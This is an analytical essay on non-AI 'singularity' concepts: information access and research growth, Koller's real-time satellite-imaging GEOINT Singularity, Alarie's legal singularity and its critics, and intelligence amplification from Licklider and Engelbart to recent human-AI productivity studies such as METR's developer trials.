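Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from chatbots with learning from web search in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), using seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for somebody else. Chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and varied less from person to person.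 Readers who didn't know which method the writer had used were less inclined to follow the chatbot users' advice. The difference remained when both groups received the same facts, so chatbot errors don't explain it. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn by comparing and combining sources, which a ready-made summary does for them.

Participants in short experiments have little at stake, and a gardener who can ask again next week may not need to remember much. Mokyr's distinction suggests that learning less would matter mainly to people trying to improve a technique, because they need some grasp of why it works. A summary is often enough for people who only need to know how to use it.

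The last step of the loop, in which people share what they have worked out, may suffer more. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the answers stayed up for everyone. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. A programmer can easily get an answer from a chatbot, but nobody else can find the exchange. If many people stop recording what they work out, less new knowledge will become public, even as existing knowledge becomes easier to access.

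### One-off gains or faster growth

The simplest way to represent cheaper access in Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^φ, is to raise δ, so that the same researchers get more done. The faster growth doesn't last, just as it doesn't after a one-time increase in the number of researchers. In the same economy as before, with λ = 1, φ = −2 and 3% more researchers each year, access that makes research 30% more productive immediately raises growth in technology from 1% to 1.3% a year. After about 19 years half of that increase is gone, and in the long run technology ends up about 9% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. In a field like computer chips, with φ at 0.8, the same improvement eventually makes technology 3.7 times as advanced, but growth still returns to its earlier rate.

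The reprinted books fit this picture reasonably well. Citations to them rose for about a decade after the war and then stayed roughly level until 1970. The internet is a much larger test. It cut access costs further than Otlet or Wells had hoped, but Bloom and his co-authors found that American research productivity kept falling. It might have fallen faster without the internet, which we can't test. But if cheap access were enough to set off runaway growth, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

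Wider access could permanently increase growth if it raised φ instead, and it might, because old discoveries that nobody can find don't help people make new ones. In the same economy, raising φ from −2 to −1 would lift long-run growth from 1% to 1.5% a year, as long as the number of researchers kept growing. A finite-time singularity with only human researchers would require φ to exceed 1.

None of the four access studies measures φ, which would require decades of data on a whole field. Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment is the best historical candidate for a change in φ, because growth sped up and then didn't fade, whereas it had faded after earlier bursts of invention. Access costs were falling at the time, but so was the cost of making precise instruments, and the number of people who could use them was rising.

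## Complete, real-time information in a single field

Otlet and Wells wanted to open all recorded knowledge to everyone. Two later proposals would each make only one kind of information complete and immediately available, and both call that state a "singularity". One concerns activity on the earth's surface and the other what the law requires. Their narrower scope makes them easier to define and check, and the geospatial proposal included forecasts for dates that have now passed.

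### From the geo-singularity to the GEOINT Singularity

Herring, Goolgasian and Truitt (2019), who worked in the satellite analysis business, introduced the geospatial version in *The Geo-Singularity*. They used the term for analysts and machines working together on enormous sets of live data. Software scans satellite images, news and social media for anything unusual, such as a sudden change in activity at a refinery. Analysts check and interpret what the software flags, and their corrections improve it. Herring and colleagues wrote that such systems make an analyst ten times as capable, but gave no measurement to support the figure.

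Later that year, Josef Koller, a space policy analyst at the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, adapted the idea into the "GEOINT Singularity," a state in which the general public has real-time access to geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) everywhere on earth. An intelligence agency could achieve the geo-singularity in secret, but Koller's version requires public access, which makes it an information-access singularity for a single subject.

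Koller expected it to come from three trends. Companies were launching large groups of small satellites, some with radar that works at night and through clouds. AI was getting better at interpreting the pictures, which would soon be too numerous for people to interpret by hand. In 2017 the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had said the agency would need eight million analysts within 20 years to cope with the expected data. Finally, mobile networks and internet satellites would carry the results to anyone with a phone.

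Real-time pictures are difficult because of a trade-off between watching continuously and seeing detail. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same place, but it is about 36,000 kilometers up. The smallest detail a telescope can make out is roughly

1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

To see details one meter across in visible light, a satellite in geostationary orbit would need a mirror about 22 meters wide, over three times the width of the James Webb Space Telescope's. From 600 kilometers up, a 37-centimeter mirror is enough, but the satellite passes out of view within minutes. Sharp, continuous coverage therefore requires many satellites in low orbits.

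Koller called his singularity hypothetical and gave four reasons why the world might approach it without reaching it. Too few customers might want real-time analysis of the whole globe. Such analysis might cost too much for ordinary users. Receiving, analyzing and distributing data always takes some time. And new communication satellites might shift the gap between people with and without good connections rather than close it.

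### How the forecasts turned out

| Company | Plans Koller described in 2019 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Daily pictures of the whole earth, already being taken by about 150 satellites | Daily imaging continued |
| EarthNow | About 500 satellites sending live video of almost anywhere | No live service |
| Live Earth | Continuous pictures from geostationary orbit | No live service |
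| SatRevolution | 82 satellites by 2023 and real-time imaging by 2026 | A handful of satellites |
| OneWeb | Internet service from 720 satellites | Bankruptcy and rescue in 2020, then a working network of over 600 |
| Starlink | Over 12,000 internet satellites, which would take decades to deploy | More than 10,000 launched by October 2025 |

Connectivity improved faster than Koller expected, but the companies that promised live pictures didn't deliver them. Analysis has probably also improved faster than expected, since anyone can now ask an AI assistant to compare two satellite images. The main shortage is now of recent, detailed pictures.

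Companies photograph places much more often than they used to. Maxar, which now calls its imaging business Vantor, completed a group of six satellites in 2025 and advertises up to 15 visits a day, or an average of one every 96 minutes, to the best-placed locations. The images show details as small as about 30 centimeters, but a customer has to request them. Ordinary cameras also can't see through clouds, which cover about two-thirds of the earth at any time.

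Cost is still a serious obstacle. Koller cited a price of around $5 per square kilometer, falling by 3% to 5% a year. At $5, one picture of a city covering 100 square kilometers costs $500, and hourly pictures cost $12,000 a day. If prices have fallen as forecast, the hourly service would still cost at least $8,400 a day in 2026. Many customers now buy subscriptions under private contracts, so it is hard to know how the average price has changed. Pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but they show details only down to about 10 meters and are taken roughly every five days.

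Koller's doubts about demand also look reasonable. *Eyes Wide Open* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2024) found that entrepreneurs were starting remote-sensing companies ten times as fast around 2015 as a decade earlier, but that the pace had since slowed. It urged the US government to buy more from these companies, partly because government purchases keep them in business when the market is weak. An industry that relies on governments for steady income has little reason to build a live service for everyone. Starlink reaches remote places, but the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

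### Pictures that exist but stay hidden

Koller's list of obstacles leaves out deliberate refusal, though much of his paper is about it. American licenses allow the government to impose "shutter control", an order to temporarily stop collecting or distributing images of a particular place. Koller argued that such limits give a false sense of security, because they don't bind foreign companies. Breaking Defense's *GEOINT Singularity* adds that earlier American restrictions on selling radar images had let European companies dominate that market.

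The United States has since loosened its rules. In 2006, American companies had to wait 24 hours before releasing pictures with 82-centimeter detail to anyone the government had not approved. After further limits expired in 2023, one company published a radar image with 16-centimeter detail. O'Connor and Curlee conclude that technology now limits what American companies can sell more than regulation does.

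Companies that are allowed to sell satellite images can still choose not to. In late 2023, Planet and other companies delayed or restricted images of Gaza during the war there. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images for several days while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The US could do this without stopping any satellite from taking pictures, because it had bought the images and controlled the accounts Ukrainians used to view them. More satellites would not have solved either problem unless their owners had been willing to share the images.

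Withholding an image can also reveal a location. In 2020 journalists at BuzzFeed News noticed that the Chinese mapping service Baidu showed blank squares over known detention camps in Xinjiang. They searched for similar blanks, checked those locations in other companies' satellite images and identified more than 260 fortified compounds. Journalists have also used satellite images to check official denials. When Russia said that bodies in the Ukrainian town of Bucha had appeared only after its troops left in 2022, the *New York Times* found them in images taken weeks earlier.

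The effects on war are less clear. O'Connor and Curlee cite an American policy review, according to which intelligence from space exposed Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion and helped unite other countries against Russia. Russia still invaded, and two years later Ukraine surprised it with an advance into the Kursk region, although both armies had been watching from above throughout the war. A picture can show where vehicles are without showing what their commanders intend. Koller advised armed forces to get better at concealment and deception instead of depending on limits to commercial satellites. If they follow his advice, people will have more reason to doubt the growing number of images.

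Koller mentioned privacy only briefly. In a satellite picture with 30-centimeter detail, an adult seen from above covers one or two pixels and a car about 90, so the picture can't show faces but can show who has a car in the driveway. The information becomes more sensitive when somebody combines it with other records, and not everyone who can see the pictures has those records. In 2022 the French tax authorities announced that software had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. The homeowners could have looked at the same photographs, but only the tax office had the property records to compare them with.

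### A law with an answer for everything

Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor at the University of Toronto, coined the term "legal singularity". Speed laws illustrate the basic idea. A law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed can suit every road and all weather, but drivers learn what it means only when a court judges them afterward. A limit of 50 kilometers an hour is clear in advance but too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. Lawmakers could write a separate limit for every combination of road, weather and driver, but nobody could memorize them all. If software displayed the right limit on the dashboard, the law could become far more complicated and still be easier to follow.

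In *The Path of the Law* (2016), Alarie expected three gradual changes, using tax law as his example. First, better predictions of what courts will decide would help people settle disputes. Lawmakers would then replace vague standards with increasingly detailed rules that people could look up before acting. Finally, the law in every field would be completely specified and would stay "(more or less) in positive and normative equilibrium". In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Alarie and Abdi Aidid called this state "functional completeness", in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. People could still disagree about the facts, but once they agreed on them, the legal consequences would be clear.

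Both have worked at Blue J, a company Alarie co-founded in 2015 to sell software that answers questions about tax and employment law. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) reports that their models predict with over 90% accuracy how American courts will apply one tax doctrine, a test of whether a transaction has any real purpose besides saving tax. This is an impressive result, but it needs to be compared with a baseline. If the government won 85% of such cases, always predicting a government win would be 85% accurate. A 2016 model by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, which correctly predicted 79% of a set of European Court of Human Rights decisions, had a different problem. It used the court's summary of the facts from the judgment itself, which nobody has before the case is decided.

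Accurate prediction also doesn't make the law complete. In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a mostly favorable review, Alschner (2023) points out that Aidid and Alarie promise certainty, but the tools they favor produce probabilities. If software calculates an 80% chance that a worker counts as an independent contractor, the law on that worker is still uncertain. Lawmakers could remove the uncertainty by writing rules that a computer can execute step by step, but such rules are laborious to write and often can't capture the law's purpose. Prediction could show lawmakers where the law is unclear, but they would still have to decide what it should be.

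### What a complete law might lose

The legal scholars Christopher Markou and Simon Deakin doubt that law can be complete, because people change it by arguing about it. In *Ex Machina Lex* (2019), they called functional completeness a mirage and used the classification of workers as their main example. The line between an employee and a contractor has moved with the economy and politics. When drivers began taking jobs through Uber's app, British courts had to decide how categories from an older kind of work applied to them. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the drivers were "workers", with rights to a minimum wage and paid holidays, even though their contracts described them as independent. Markou and Deakin argue that automating such a decision would hide the political choice in it.

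Deakin and Markou (2022), in *Evolutionary Interpretation*, accepted that machine learning resembles one part of how law develops, the slow correction of errors through appeals and repeated cases. They thought it unlikely to capture the other part, in which lawyers stretch the language of old decisions to cover new facts. Markou added a related point from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, that one ruling by a high court can overturn a hundred earlier cases but may count as only one example among a hundred and one in a statistical model. This was a good objection to the models of the 2010s. A current language model can read the new ruling and apply it immediately, and it can also suggest how to extend an old one. But even a very good prediction doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that the law should change.

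Predicting that a legal argument will fail can also keep the law from changing. Suppose software gives a new argument a 5% chance of success. Most clients will settle or give up, so courts will rarely hear the argument, and the record will keep showing that it fails. This feedback loop would slow legal change rather than speed it up. It would matter most for people whom earlier courts treated badly, because predictions about their new cases would be based on their past defeats.

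Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, assumed for the sake of argument that the technology would work and asked what would be lost. He distinguished two reasons for wanting predictable law. The weaker, which he traced to Thomas Hobbes, is that people can plan their lives if they know what officials will do. The stronger, from John Locke, is that officials who have to announce and justify their rules can't easily treat people arbitrarily. Software that predicts every decision correctly would satisfy Hobbes, but it wouldn't satisfy Locke if nobody could find out the reasons for its answers, because citizens would have nothing to argue against. Weber also worried that rules tailored to each person would weaken the idea that everyone lives under the same law.

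In reply, Aidid and Alarie argue that these critics compare the legal singularity with a legal system that has never existed. Most people today can't find out what the law requires of them, and many can't afford a lawyer to tell them. Uncertainty favors whoever can pay for more litigation. Deakin and Markou describe legal reasoning as a kind of experiment, and Aidid and Alarie respond that the experiment is carried out on people's lives, liberty and property. They add that the law already treats people differently according to their circumstances, as tax rates do, and that computational law would use the same rules and facts that judges use.

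This reply is strong on access but much weaker on the right to challenge a decision. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains a lot from a free and mostly reliable answer, and Deakin and Markou's theory of legal evolution is little help to her. But Markou answers that when software applies the rules, discretion moves to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception, and that the public can rarely question them.

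From 2015, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits through a scheme known as Robodebt, which spread people's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had truthfully reported no income. The calculation was fast, consistent and predictable, but unlawful, and the government eventually agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. Robodebt supports Weber's claim that predictable decisions can still be arbitrary. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, so it isn't evidence that better software would make the same mistake.

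### AI in legal work

Language models have brought cheap legal answers closer than the prediction tools of 2016 did. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. The students with AI were substantially more productive on most tasks, and their work was often better. This supports Aidid and Alarie's claim that technology can make legal help cheaper, but it doesn't show that the law itself became more certain.

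Reliability has been a bigger problem. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested specialized research tools from two leading legal publishers and found false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Models available in 2026 are much more capable, but courts have continued to find invented citations in lawyers' filings. A public database of such cases, compiled by the researcher Damien Charlotin, has passed 1,000 entries. An answer is of limited use for planning if the user has to pay a lawyer to check it.

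Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested judgment more directly in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether precedent supported him. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions and precedent had almost no effect, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Aidid and Alarie could cite this as evidence that machines would apply the law more consistently. Deakin and Markou could reply that the law sometimes improves because judges depart from precedent. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, which is about what a good judge should do.

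### Why a complete field does not run away

Some critics have treated the legal singularity as a kind of intelligence explosion. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) described it as the result of machines designing ever more powerful machines, though they acknowledged that Alarie didn't consider human-level AI necessary. In Canadian Lawyer's *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie describes the technological singularity as a "runaway process" but says his own idea is about making the law more transparent, certain and predictable.

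Both proposals define an end state rather than a runaway process. In each, AI helps produce transparency, but neither definition requires that transparency to lead to better AI.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. Let C be the share of relevant questions that people can answer immediately, so that C can't exceed 1. If work on the problem closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year, then

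dC/dt = k(1 − C)

where k sets the pace. Suppose half the questions have immediate answers now and the gap halves every year. The share rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%, so each year's gain is half the previous one. Progress is fastest at the beginning, the reverse of what happens in an intelligence explosion.

The ceiling remains even with feedback, such as the loop Herring and colleagues described, in which analysts' understanding improves the system and the system improves their understanding. If having more answers makes it easier to get the rest, the equation becomes dC/dt = kC(1 − C). Growth then speeds up until half the questions have answers and slows down afterward, which gives the S-shaped curve that Modis fitted to history. The analysts' corrections make the software better at recognizing refineries, but not at designing satellites or AI systems.

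What counts as complete information can change, because satellite companies can add sharper cameras and new wavelengths, and legislatures keep making new laws. Alarie now prefers to call the legal singularity an ongoing process of improvement, according to the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*. Aidid and Alarie, in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, define it as a future state of "ongoing functional completeness". This is more plausible than the lasting equilibrium of 2016, because the world that law deals with keeps changing. Keeping up with those changes takes continual work, but the definition gives no reason to expect that work to accelerate.

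Neither proposal requires a superhuman mind, which Vinge considered necessary even for his "Digital Gaia" of networked devices. The legal proposal reverses Vinge's prediction horizon, since its purpose is to let people know in advance what will happen to them. It would resemble Vinge's idea only if the law became so complicated that people could predict its answers but no longer understand the reasons for them. Alarie accepted that possibility in 2016, when he wrote of a legal system that no person could completely understand.

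## Tools that amplify human thinking

Intelligence amplification (IA) uses tools, interfaces and training to increase what people can do intellectually while keeping them part of the system. It is meant to help them work out what information means, which they still have to do even if they can look up everything. Its two founding texts appeared in 1960 and 1962, when a computer filled a room and most users waited hours or days for an answer.

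### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Soon afterward, he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of the early research on interactive computing.

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a log of his working hours. About 85% of the time he counted as thinking went into getting ready to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures so that he could compare them, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

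If a computer had done that 85% instantly, Licklider would have finished the same work nearly seven times as fast, but a gain of this kind can happen only once. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a computer would have let him attempt better problems too, a benefit that a log of hours can't measure. He was the only subject, and he admitted that he mainly kept records during the study.

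Computers of the time could solve a problem only after someone had fully specified it. Licklider wanted them to help formulate the problem as well. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare cases, while the computer would run simulations, test the hypotheses against data and draw graphs.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider took this to mean that there would be five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", his suggested name for systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate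 completely, in which people did whatever the machine could not.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated the user as one part of a larger system. The other parts are artifacts, such as pencils and computers; language, including the concepts a person thinks with; methods for tackling problems; and the training a person needs to use the rest.

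One of Engelbart's examples was a typewriter with a pen-like reader that copies any line the writer runs it over. Besides saving some typing, it would make drafts easier to rearrange, so a writer might start by putting down thoughts in any order, and could then manage more complicated arguments and keep more elaborate files. Because one new tool can lead people to reorganize much of how they work, Engelbart wanted to develop tools, methods and training together.

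Engelbart proposed to begin with computer programmers. His 1962 report gives nine reasons, including that it is easy to check whether a program works. The last reason was that his researchers were programmers, so better tools for programmers would also speed up the research on tools. Engelbart later recalled that this feedback was the first thing he called "bootstrapping". According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), the approach also gave him quick results to show the military agencies that funded the lab. On December 9, 1968, his team demonstrated its system in San Francisco. Communications of the ACM lists the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing among the inventions shown.

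Engelbart later extended bootstrapping to organizations of every kind. In *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, Engelbart and Engelbart (1991) divided their work into three activities, which are easy to follow at a company that makes mousetraps:

- A work is what the organization exists to do. Here it is making mousetraps.
- B work improves A work, for example by introducing a faster assembly process.
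- C work improves B work, for example by teaching the company to run better trials of new processes.

If B work makes the company 2% more productive every year, the company is 49% more productive after 20 years. If C work also makes B work 10% more effective every year, the annual gain rises from 2% to 2.2%, then 2.42%, and so on. After 20 years the company is about three times as productive, and the annual gain has reached 12%. This is the same double exponential growth as in Kurzweil's model.

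The loop closes when C work improves something that all three activities need, such as planning or learning from mistakes. The people doing C work then get better at it too, so the 10% rises. If it rose in proportion to the company's productivity, the equation would have a finite-time singularity.

These figures are only illustrative, and real ones are lacking. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* compares two hypothetical organizations, one with an active C team and one without. Engelbart was disappointed with how few of his ideas people took up. Karabeg (2014) reports in *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* that he felt the world had understood and used only 3.6% of them.

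In Good's loop, the machine takes over the designer's job and each new machine is a better designer, whereas in Engelbart's, people keep the job and get better tools for it. Any work that people still do at their old pace then limits the speed of the whole process, like the bottlenecks in AI research. Engelbart expected methods, concepts and training to improve along with the machines, which would raise that limit. But there is also a limit to how fast people can learn new methods.

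### Why Engelbart's tools produced no takeoff

In November 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as part of a longer debate on the intelligence explosion that they and colleagues later published as a book. Hanson had imagined a company, UberTool, that would use its own tools to improve those tools until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. In "Engelbart as UberTool?" he named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help improve one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson asked what odds of "taking over the world" it would have been reasonable to give such a team.

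Yudkowsky answered in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting saves effort, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a word processor can't improve. If Engelbart overestimated the effort of using a typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected productivity gain of 20% would be only 2%. The loop also continues only if each gain produces further gains. If each gain is a tenth as large as the one before, an initial gain of 20% levels off at about 22%.

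He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If the team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by 0.5%.

Yudkowsky's factor of ten was an illustration, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. The argument about outside progress is stronger, because Engelbart's lab bought its computers and its tools did very little to improve the next generation of chips. Hanson's example shows that foresight, a good team and tools that help make tools are not enough for a takeoff. But it is one example, and a lab with more money and better marketing might have got further.

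One reader replied that Engelbart had more or less succeeded, because nobody could design the next generation of chips without computers built from the last one. Yudkowsky responded that a civilization can grow quickly by its own historical standards without any one project racing ahead of it. Both points are right. Computers do help people design better computers, but progress through this loop has been slow. Chip designers got better computers year after year, and their research productivity still fell. Yudkowsky expected a different result if the tool were itself a mind that could take over the intellectual work done by the outside world. AI systems that do AI research come much closer to this than Engelbart's mouse did.

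### Vinge's easier road

Vinge treated intelligence amplification (IA) as a serious rival to AI, and he counted every gain in finding and sharing information as a gain in intelligence. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected IA to be a much easier road to superhuman intellect than AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in people. AI researchers would first have to find out what a mind is and then build all of it.

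In 1993, it was reasonable for Vinge to expect that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building artificial intelligence, which seemed to require first working out how people think. But the developers of language models trained large networks on text without doing that, and the approach he considered harder turned out to be faster. His intelligence test also can't show whether a computer is amplifying a person's thinking, because someone whose computer answered every question would get the same top marks.

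Vinge also considered connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, but that adding a fast new channel to a healthy adult brain would be far harder than using the channels it already has. Progress since then fits this fairly well. In 2023 two American teams used implants to let paralyzed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, which is a great gain for someone who can't speak but still only about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

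By 2010 Vinge thought that machines had much more room to grow than networks of people, since even the best networks would connect only a few billion people. In this respect, he said, "biological life doesn't have legs". He cited the science fiction writer David Brin's idea that computers could supply scalable processing power while people supply desires and goals. This is close to Licklider's plan, except that people no longer do much of the reasoning.

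Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be safer, since people would take part in the change, but he came to doubt it. He thought that amplifying individuals might create a sinister elite, and that people inherit a deadly attitude to competition that a machine built from scratch need not have. He also thought amplification would be more dangerous if it came abruptly.

### A change in the means of thinking

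For William Benzon, a scholar of culture and cognition, the important change is in what people can think, and superhuman machines are unnecessary. In *Redefining the Coming Singularity*, Benzon (2017) argued that human history has already passed through several singularities in von Neumann's sense. People living before each one could not have imagined life after it. He and David Hays had divided cultures into four "cognitive ranks":

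| Rank | Way of thinking | Medium | Emerged about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction, through metaphor | Speech | 50,000 years ago |
| 2 | Rationalization, through defining words with other words | Writing | 5,000 years ago |
| 3 | Theory, through algorithms | Calculation | 500 years ago |
| 4 | Models, through control | Computing | 50 years ago |

At each new rank, people can examine the mental tools that their predecessors could only use. A culture reaches a rank when an influential minority can routinely think in that way, so schools and notations matter as much as individual geniuses. Engelbart similarly saw concepts and training as part of the same system as the machine.

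Each interval in the table is a tenth as long as the one before, which would put the next rank only five years back. Benzon thought this implausible because people need time to think their way out of the system they grew up in. The dates are also very rough and come from the same kind of list of turning points that Kurzweil and Modis argued over. Benzon expected a fifth rank but could not say what it would consist of, so his prediction is hard to test.

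He also used the ranks to argue against superintelligence. He thought a computer that got extremely fast at Aristotle's physics would not discover Newton's as a result, and that a machine would have to go through every rank, starting with an infant's experience of seeing and moving. He was right about speed, but the rest has not held up. Language models learned from text written at every rank at once, and they now do advanced mathematics without having had that early experience.

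### Does the person still add anything?

If a person does better with a computer than alone, the computer is useful to that person. To show that amplification has an advantage over automation, the person and computer together must also do better than the computer alone, which would mean that the person is useful too.

Chess was an early test of people and computers working together. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov on a "freestyle" tournament that Playchess.com held in 2005, in which players could use any computers they liked. Strong grandmasters entered with several machines each. A strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and they were unusually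 good at directing their machines to look deeply into particular positions. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong computer.

One tournament is weak evidence for so general a rule, and the advantage didn't last. Chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, almost all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the players contribute anything. Kasparov later called the whole period of competition a tiny dot on the timeline, followed by "game over", as Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

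*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. People who are better at a task seem to judge better when to trust the AI. Combinations also did relatively well at creating content, though few of the experiments tested this. Most of the systems were simple classifiers that gave one answer, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest.

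Much can be lost in the exchange between a person and a capable model. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods. Users left out important details and often failed to pick up the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones ask better questions.

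### Programmers with AI

Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first, and they are also the group researchers have the best evidence on. In 2025 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers. According to the trial's summary, quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

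The participants already knew their projects very well and were using tools from early 2025. They had little time to reorganize their work around those tools, a step Engelbart had considered essential. The most lasting result may be that they judged their own speed so badly.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour,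 which made it harder to attract people who disliked the conditions.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgment. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

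AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because it changes which tasks people choose. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) work out the theory in *Formal Uplift*. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the time needed to build a data dashboard from 30 hours to 3. She now spends 37 hours on her main work and 3 on a dashboard. Without AI, the same output would have taken 67 hours, so she seems to be working 1.7 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to her as 4 hours of her main work, her week is just 2.5% more valuable than if she had spent all 40 hours on her main work. In its study of engineers who used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Epoch AI similarly warned that without AI they would have built less or built something else.

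Even the lower survey figures would be a large gain for one generation of tools. Whether Engelbart's loop has started depends on how much of the extra value goes into making better tools, which the figures don't measure. A comparison of developers with and without AI also can't show whether the developers still add anything unless it includes a third group, in which the AI does the same tasks alone.

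### When amplification turns into replacement

Suppose a person checks a machine's answers. The person catches half of the mistakes but also overrules 3% of the correct answers.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes the person fixes, per 1,000 answers | Correct answers the person spoils | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 27 | 92.3% |
| 98% | 10 | 29 | 96.1% |

The person is equally skilled in both rows but helps the weaker machine and harms the better one. If d is the share of mistakes the person catches and f the share of correct answers the person spoils, checking improves accuracy only while the machine's accuracy is below

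d/(d + f)

The threshold here is about 94%. Above it, the machine is more accurate without the person, which is roughly what happened in chess. This calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious. If missing a tumor is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, checking can remain worthwhile above that threshold. But checking takes time, so a firm may stop well before the person starts to lower accuracy, especially when machines produce work faster than anyone can review it.

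People can also bring replacement closer by losing the skills they need to check the AI's work. If the person in the example caught only a quarter of the mistakes, the crossing point would fall from 94% to 89%. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case of this skill loss at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized, and differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

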